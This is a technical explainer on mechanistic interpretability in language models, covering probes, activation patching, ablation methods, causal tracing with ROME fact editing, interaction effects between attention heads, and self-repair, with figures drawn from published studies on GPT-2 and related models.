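# Mechanistic interpretability as partial causal evidence about language models

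## What a language model computes and what counts as causal evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output. Researchers look at the numbers inside the network while it runs, and usually change some of them to see how the output changes. Most of this work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the procedure that trains such a model, but the rules the trained model follows are encoded in its weights, billions of numbers learned during training.

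Testing a model from the outside can't always reveal how it works, because two models can give identical answers to every test question while one uses a general method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues make this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, and reserve "mechanistic" for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues use the term more broadly for any study that explains or modifies behaviour through internal parts, including studies that only report correlations. The label alone therefore gives little idea of how strong a study's evidence is.

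### Origins

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the backpropagation training method and inspected every weight in their small networks to see what rule each network had learned. Mueller and colleagues regard this as arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study, but networks soon became too large to inspect weight by weight.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, revived it for InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: networks consist of understandable features, weights connect those features into circuits that carry out recognisable algorithms, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. One of their best examples was a family of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. The researchers read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights, then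 set weights by hand to build a replacement that behaved much like the original. They also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a neuron need not represent only one thing.

In the late 2010s, many language researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a property such as part of speech from a model's internal numbers. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) objected that a probe establishes only a correlation, and they borrowed mediation analysis from the statistics of cause and effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin. The researchers used this method to study gender bias in language models, with neurons and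 attention heads in the role of the aspirin.

### One prompt through a transformer

Vig and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI that use the transformer design, as most current language models do. Given the prompt *The nurse said that*, a GPT-2 model scores every possible next word.

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt gives four. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector, or list of numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself,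 and whatever one layer writes into it stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it.

Each layer makes two additions. If h is the stream on entering the layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. A head computes a query vector at *that*, and a key vector at *that* and every earlier position. How closely the query matches each key determines the weight of the key's position. The head then mixes vectors from these positions according to their weights, transforms the mix, and adds the result to the stream at *that*. The weights determine which positions the head draws on, but not what it copies from them.

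The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds that vector to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the nurse prompt, Vig and colleagues report probabilities of about 22.4% for *she* and 3.1% for *he*. With *man* in place of *nurse*, the figures are 2.4% and 31.5%. The logit difference, *she* minus *he*, is therefore ln(22.4/3.1), or about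 2.0, for the nurse and about −2.6 for the man. Changing one word shifts the difference by about 4.6, and an experimenter can try to trace how that change passes through the model.

Part of the route follows from the architecture alone. The prediction comes from the stream at *that*, and an MLP takes input only from its own position, so any influence of *nurse* must have passed through at least one attention head. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow the current one. Experiments are needed to find which of the 144 heads carry the influence and what they copy. This is easier because the final stream is a plain sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs added. But the terms depend on one another, because a later head computes its contribution from a stream that earlier heads and MLPs have changed.

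### Why models are easy to experiment on

A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron or a layer's output, and its activation is the numbers it produces on a given input. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying an artificial neural network over studying a brain. An experimenter can record every activation without noise, for any number of inputs, and the neurons stay the same between experiments. She can also see every connection and its strength. Ablating a neuron (removing its contribution) or forcing it to a chosen value is trivial, whereas neuroscience needed a major advance in method to do something similar in living tissue. Different laboratories can study the same network. Much of the variation in a chatbot's answers to the same question comes from software that draws each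 word at random from the model's probabilities, and an experimenter can avoid this by working with the probabilities directly.

Researchers can run a language model twice on the same prompt, once unchanged and once with an internal value overwritten, and compare the outputs. Vig and colleagues note that this avoids what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a drug trial, the problem arises because a patient receives drug A or drug B, and nobody can observe what the other drug would have done for the same patient at the same moment.

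These experiments require access to the model's internals, which people outside a company often lack for its commercial models. Even when the experiments are easy to run, the model can be hard to understand. Mueller and colleagues observe that the full graph of a model's arithmetic is, by definition, a complete causal account of how input becomes output. That graph is far too large for a person to understand, so researchers want a much smaller account that leaves out most of the arithmetic and still correctly predicts what the model will do.

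### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to language models in *Position*. Their worked example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations h at some layer predict refusal, meaning that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). This would not show that the layer produces refusal, because an earlier layer might register something else, such as the mention of a weapon, that separately affects both h and the final answer.

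An intervention addresses that worry. The researcher replaces h with a chosen value h*, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures p(refusal | do(h = h*)), where "do" means that she set the value herself. If the model refuses more often than it does without the edit, then changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She still has no grounds for calling the layer *the* refusal mechanism, or for expecting the edit to work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's refusals.

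Counterfactual questions concern a single case. For example, after the model has complied with a harmful prompt, we can ask what change in its activations would have made it refuse that prompt.

Papers disagree somewhat about how hard this last level is. Vig and colleagues say that they can produce a model's output under any conceivable intervention, while Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Much of the difficulty depends on how the question is worded. If someone asks what an exact edit to an exact activation would have done on a recorded prompt, rerunning the model with that edit gives the answer, though only for that run. It is harder to answer whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. No activation comes labelled "recognised as harmful", so someone has to decide which numbers represent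 that recognition, what to change them to, and what to hold fixed, and the answer is only as good as those decisions. Accident investigators and regulators would mostly ask questions of this second kind.

Published papers often don't distinguish clearly between the levels. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which many authors use by convention, so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of wrong results.

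### What a probe does and does not show

Probes are more likely than most methods to cause this confusion. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the entries in a vector of activations and uses it to guess some property, such as whether a sentence is true. A researcher trains the probe on labelled examples and tests it on new ones. High accuracy shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the activations. But the formula is part of the probe, and the model itself may not compute it.

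A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. The usual check, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, is a control task that gives word types random labels. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its score is weak evidence about the concept. Even when a probe detects information that the model does encode, the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when their task does not require them.

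Later experiments show a gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer was tested on trials where the model had chosen the wrong answer, and it recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a transformer that counts objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations of image patches containing objects, but changing those activations had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, changing the corresponding activations did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. A poor probe score therefore doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant.

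Even when a probe points to roughly the right layers, it may not show where intervening has the most effect. For Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that is informative from layer 0 to layer 15, while the effect of intervening peaks at layer 5. The direction a probe finds can also mislead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the direction of a probe for true and false statements into learned features, each a direction meant to represent one concept. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour fairly rarely. Removing features chosen for both their closeness and how active they were changed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often.

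One remedy is to treat the probe's result as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction that carries a property, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Removing the direction may also remove other information stored along it. For some purposes, a correlation is enough. A probe that flags deceptive answers need not identify their cause, provided that the correlation holds on new inputs.

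### Where, what, and on which prompts

Once an intervention has shown that a component matters, researchers still have to explain where in the model the computation happens and what algorithm it carries out. The gender-bias study made more progress on location. Vig and colleagues changed the pronoun in prompts such as *The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she* and measured how much of the effect passed through each attention head of GPT-2 small. Intervening on ten heads together matched the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six heads their search picked out were in layers 4 and 5. In the neuron experiment, the effect was strongest in the word embeddings and the first layer. The two experiments used different prompts and interventions, so their results do not contradict each other, but the location clearly depends on the kind of component examined.

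The same study offers only hints about the algorithm. Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended to the person who fit the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other candidate. This looks like a step in working out who the pronoun refers to. But an attention pattern shows only which positions a head draws on. Finding out what the head copies from those positions, and how later layers use it, would take further experiments.

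Knowing where in a model a computation happens may be enough to edit or steer the model, but predicting its behaviour on new inputs takes more. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request, either because the request is toxic or because it mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. Interventions might locate both mechanisms at the same layer, and both could produce the same refusals on an ordinary set of test prompts. But only a model that responds to toxicity itself is likely to answer a harmless question that mentions the group. To tell the two mechanisms apart, a researcher has to state the proposed algorithm, change one of its variables inside the model, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

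Similarly, showing that a component matters on certain prompts does not show how the model works. Vig and colleagues measured the total effect of changing a word as the proportional change in the ratio between the probabilities of two continuations. In their nurse example, the ratio of *he* to *she* rises from 0.14 to 13.1, an effect of 92.6. The average effect in GPT-2 small was about 112 over 2,873 prompts built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. It was 0.25 and 0.10 on two other sets of prompts, where the bias shows in how the model resolves a pronoun. Vig and colleagues warn that effect sizes are hard to compare across such different prompts. This limits what one can say about gender bias in GPT-2 as a whole. Even on the prompts tested, as Joshi and colleagues stress, an intervention that suffices to change an output does not show whether the component was necessary or whether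 another route through the network could have produced the same word.

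## Activation patching: swapping one internal state at a time

Vig and colleagues intervened on heads and neurons using what researchers now call activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring the change in output. This has become the usual way to test whether a single component matters for a behaviour.

### The procedure

A patching experiment starts with two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use *The Colosseum is in* and *The Louvre is in*. Here, the first serves as the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, the answer *Rome*. The second serves as the corrupted prompt, which differs from the first in one relevant detail and leads the model to answer *Paris*. The two should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in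 the other.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, cache (store) its activations, and record the logit difference, *Rome* minus *Paris*.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer at one token, with its cached clean value. Later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
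4. Compare the logit difference in the patched run with the other two.

Researchers usually repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component of a given kind. Testing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. For large models, many researchers use faster approximations based on gradients.

To make results comparable across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

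recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 in the patched run. Recovery is then (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, meaning that overwriting a single activation closed 60% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips it to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the statistics easier but hides any component that works against the behaviour. The score is also unreliable when the two prompts give almost the same logit difference, because the denominator is then close to zero.

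### The indirect effect

Patching gets its causal interpretation from mediation analysis, where the quantity of interest is the natural indirect effect. This is the change in the output when the input stays at its baseline value and only the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other input. Write Y(x, m) for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt x with the chosen component set to m, and M(x) for the value that the component naturally takes on x. With the corrupted prompt as the baseline,

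indirect effect = Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted, M(corrupted))

The first term comes from the patched run and the second from the ordinary corrupted run. In the invented example, the indirect effect is 1 − (−2) = 3. Recovery is the indirect effect divided by the total effect of switching prompts, which is 5, so recovery is 3/5, or 60%.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls quantities like the first term "cross-world" counterfactuals, and in medicine statisticians need extra assumptions to estimate them. In a language model, the patched run gives the exact value for a given pair of prompts. Researchers need to estimate only when they average over a sample of pairs to draw conclusions about prompts outside the sample.

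Papers use the name "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Judea Pearl's definition, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), keeps the input at its baseline, as above. The textbook's definition keeps the treatment switched on so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows the textbook, using "natural indirect effect" only for patches into a clean run and calling the quantity in the formula above the "pure" indirect effect. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check which run received the patch.

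### Restoring and damaging

The direction of patching also affects which claim the experiment supports. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

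They explain this with two imaginary circuits in which components A and B feed into a component C. If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but damaging either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, but damaging A alone does nothing, because B still works. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss half of a simple mechanism. The two directions can give different results in real models too, since a component's effect may depend on the states of other components.

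"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because a late component can pass the test even when other components do most of the computation. In another of their imaginary examples, a model completes *Nobel Peace* with *Prize*. An attention head copies information about *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of *Prize*. Restoring the head alone does not help, but restoring the neuron's clean value brings the answer back even though the head is still corrupted, because the cached value already reflects what the head did in the clean run.

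### Ablation

When no matched prompt is available, researchers often ablate a component instead, replacing its activation with an uninformative value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another prompt drawn at random. If the other prompt is matched, ablation is the same operation as damaging a clean run.

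Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which any of these replacements can hurt performance. The replacement deletes information that later layers needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. They call this spoofing.

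To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation searches for the constant replacement value that does the least damage on the task. Like zero or mean ablation, it removes all the information the component could pass to later layers about the particular prompt, so any extra loss under those methods must come from the choice of replacement. The table compares the methods for the median component of GPT-2 small on prompts such as *When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to*, where the right answer is *John*.

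| Method | Replacement value | Loss under optimal ablation, as a share of loss under this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 33.0% |
| Resampling | Value on a random prompt from the task | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | Value on the same prompt with other names | 88.9% |

By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from the odd replacement value. Other work is consistent with this. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation required keeping more components to preserve a model's performance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score chatbot answers, suggests zero ablation only when no contrasting pair is available. Counterfactual ablation scores well in the table, but its replacement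 value depends on the prompt, so it may leave some useful information in place.

### What the corrupted prompt and the metric decide

A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt is *The Louvre is in*, the experiment traces how the model represents the landmark. If the corrupted prompt is an Italian translation of the clean one, it traces how the model represents the language. If the clean prompt calls for the Colosseum's city and the corrupted one for its country, it traces which attribute the model looks up. Any component that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, however important it is. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden would not find a component that represents "political leader".

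Even small changes to the corrupted prompt can affect which components patching finds. For the sentence *When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to*, other researchers had already identified three attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name, *Mary*, to the output. Patching found at most one of the three when Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second *John*, but almost every version of the method found all three when they instead corrupted *Mary* and the first *John*.

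Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens, so they don't have to write a matched prompt. But the noise can disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. On clean prompts, the three copying heads' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. With noise, their attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, whereas swapping the names kept the usual pattern with the roles reversed. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible.

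The metric matters for similar reasons. The logit difference between *Mary* and *John* isolates the choice between the two names because it is unaffected by a component that raises the scores of all names equally. Probability does not isolate that choice, and it responds unevenly to changes in logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Using probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. As a result, a head known to work against the right answer was missed when they measured probability but found when they measured the logit difference.

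The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that breaks the model tends to make all answers about equally likely. In the invented example, such a patch would move the logit difference from −2 to 0, giving a recovery of 0.4 without restoring any knowledge of the Colosseum. To rule this out, a researcher can check whether the score of *Rome* rose or only the score of *Paris* fell.

### Causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL

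In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a well-known early use of patching, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, stores facts. They named their procedure causal tracing. They gave the model prompts such as *The Space Needle is in downtown*, added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens so that the model tended to lose the answer *Seattle*, and then restored the clean activation at one token and one layer. They measured the probability of the correct answer, averaged over 1,000 factual statements.

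The noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from those states. At the subject's last token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

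Meng and colleagues also held the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state while restoring the stream at various layers. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, so their influence must normally pass through the MLPs above them. Holding attention fixed in the same way did not produce this pattern. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

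They tested the idea by editing weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one matrix in an MLP layer as a memory that links subjects to facts, and makes a small change to the matrix so that the model says, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this result alone is weak evidence that the researchers had found the right place. They relied more on the finding that ROME's edits carried over to rephrased questions without changing answers about other subjects.

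Later work made the location look less sharp. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of matched prompts. When they swapped subjects instead of adding noise, the peak in the middle layers was only a fifth to a half as high. Part of the original peak also came from restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once. In their tests, this had 1.4 to 1.75 times the summed effect of restoring the same layers one at a time. The contrast between tokens also depended on the metric. With swapped subjects, the subject's last token had 4.33 times the effect of its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda do not call the original findings illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

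### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues had used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also shows where to edit individual facts. They traced each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to replace it with a falsehood at each of several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing does show where to edit, edits at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

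Stronger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures need some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most strongly linked to editing success when the edit forced the model to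 give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task of little practical value. The main result also held when they located facts by setting activations to zero, so it does not depend on noise alone.

This counts heavily against using causal tracing to choose a layer to edit. It also weakens the common practice of locating a behaviour, editing the model there, and treating a successful edit as proof of the location. If edits work nearly as well at layers where tracing finds little effect, success at the traced layer is poor evidence that the behaviour is located there.

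The result is compatible with tracing being right about the states it measured. Tracing identifies activations that carry information about the answer during a particular run, and these need not be in the same layers as the weights one can change to produce a different answer. The layers can differ because a transformer builds up information over many layers, and Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their experiments covered short English prompts about simple facts in two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so the result might not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

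### What a patching result supports

A well-run patching experiment supports a causal claim about one component, one metric and one set of prompts. The claim should also name the direction of the patch and the source of the replacement value. Asiaee treats the score as an average over a declared set of prompts and interventions, which makes it possible to calculate how many tests a claim needs. By a standard bound, about 740 randomly drawn tests are enough to estimate average recovery to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The guarantee applies only to prompts drawn in the same way.

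Other experiments can strengthen the claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches that copy unrelated states. If copying an unrelated activation gives the same recovery, the original result probably reflects general disruption. Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because later components sometimes compensate for a damaged one. High scores can also mislead, particularly when researchers patch a chosen direction within a component and activate a pathway that the model does not normally use.

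In the invented Colosseum example, a recovery of 0.6 that survived these checks would show that the patched MLP output carries information that moves this model from *Paris* towards *Rome* on this pair of prompts. It would not show that the layer stores the fact, or that the same layer matters when someone asks which amphitheatre tourists visit in Rome.

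## Where single-component tests mislead

A patching score measures one component's effect while the rest of the model stays in the state that one prompt produced. If the effect depends on that state, a component that matters can score close to zero.

### Two components and four runs

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two circuits in which damaging a component gives different results from restoring it. To express these circuits in numbers, suppose a model's output, f(a, b), depends on two components, A and B. The values a and b are 1 when the corresponding component has its clean activation and 0 when it has its corrupted one. The clean run gives f(1,1), the corrupted run gives f(0,0), and the two mixed runs give f(1,0) and f(0,1).

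If the output f(A, B) is A OR B, one clean component is enough. Damaging A in the clean run changes the output by f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 = 0, but restoring A in the corrupted run changes it by f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 1 − 0 = 1.

If the output is A AND B, the results swap. Damaging A has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1, and restoring it has an effect of 0 − 0 = 0. The gap between the two experiments is the interaction effect:

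interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

| | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(1,1), f(1,0), f(0,1), f(0,0) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Effect of damaging A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of restoring A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In every column, the effect of damaging A equals the effect of restoring A plus the interaction. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any f. The two experiments give the same result only when the interaction is zero, as it is when the components' contributions add.

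### Interaction effects in GPT-2

In a transformer, B stands for everything that bypasses the component under test, namely the residual stream from earlier layers and, for an attention head, the other heads in its layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the same identity holds in this setting.

Researchers most often rank components by damaging them in a clean run. The indirect effect they report therefore combines the interaction with the effect of restoring the component, and it doesn't show how much comes from each.

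Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × C

Here δM is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δB is the change in what bypasses it, and C is the greatest curvature, over the region between the four runs, of the function that turns the residual stream into the output score. If that function is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), its curvature and the interaction are both zero, however far apart the activations are. Otherwise the interaction can grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. In six heads of GPT-2 small, it grew roughly in proportion to that distance.

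The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects how closely the two experiments agree. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the damaging and restoring experiments ranked GPT-2 small's heads in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In the indirect-object task, which uses the earlier sentences about John giving something to Mary, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used entirely new names with no repetition. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names was 0.15.

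The indirect-object task is useful for studying the disagreement because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out, largely by hand, a circuit of 26 heads that performs it in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using new names in the corrupted version. For five of the heads, the table gives changes in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

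| Head | Role in the circuit | Rise when restored | Fall when damaged | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| L8H6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
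| L10H7 | Lowers the score of the right name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest restoring effect of any head, but damaging it removes only about a ninth as much. Restoring L9H6 helps, but damaging it also helps slightly. Damaging L5H5 has a larger effect than restoring it. Restoring this head alone achieves almost nothing because the corrupted prompt lacks the repeated name that the rest of the mechanism needs.

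Neither ranking is reliable alone. Four backup heads, which copy the right name much as L9H9 does, rank between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by damage. Eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position rank in the top 26 by damage but not by restoration. Swapping the names would bring the two rankings closer together, but L5H5 and the three other heads of its type would then fall outside the top 26 by damage, so a smaller interaction doesn't guarantee a better picture of the circuit.

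Scores for single heads also fail to predict the effect of replacing many heads at once. Replacing the 26 circuit heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than replacing the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

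The sign of an interaction is only a partial guide to a head's role. A negative value suggests redundancy, as in the OR example. Yet three of the four backup heads that resemble L9H9 had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were working. L10H2, whose own interaction was close to zero, became about six times as important once those heads were removed. Finding such relationships directly requires ablating heads together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and current models have many more.

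These figures are averages over one family of sentences. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the restoring effect varied between prompts by more than its average. Some standard tests of interpretability methods would also miss the problem. Of 129 small transformers built from known programs for one benchmark, 99 had no measurable interaction, so success on them is weak evidence of how a method handles interactions in a trained language model.

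### Self-repair

Redundancy can also appear only after an ablation, when later components change their behaviour to compensate for the one removed. This is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues found it in the indirect-object task: when they removed the main name-copying heads, other heads took over part of the copying.

To measure self-repair, researchers compare what a head contributes with what the model loses. Because the final stream is a sum, they can calculate how much a head's own output adds to the logit of the right token. This is the head's direct effect, which leaves out any influence through later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

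self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and an ablation removes that contribution. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has replaced 60% of the head's contribution.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named the phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model from Google DeepMind on factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport a person plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the model's top answer with the effect of ablating it, which meant replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect implied, because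 it might also break later layers. On most prompts and in most layers, ablation did less damage than that, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in late layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers trained the model without it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would be an obvious reason for backups to develop.

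Those experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models, on ordinary text from the training data. They still found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete and erratic. The model could make up for almost all of a head's effect on one token and hardly any of it on another, and sometimes it did better without the head. An analyst therefore can't correct ablation scores by assuming that a fixed share of every head's effect, say 70%, is repaired.

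Some of this repair requires no backup component. Before converting the stream into logits, the model divides it by a number S proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no later component responds to the ablation, the change in the right token's logit is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

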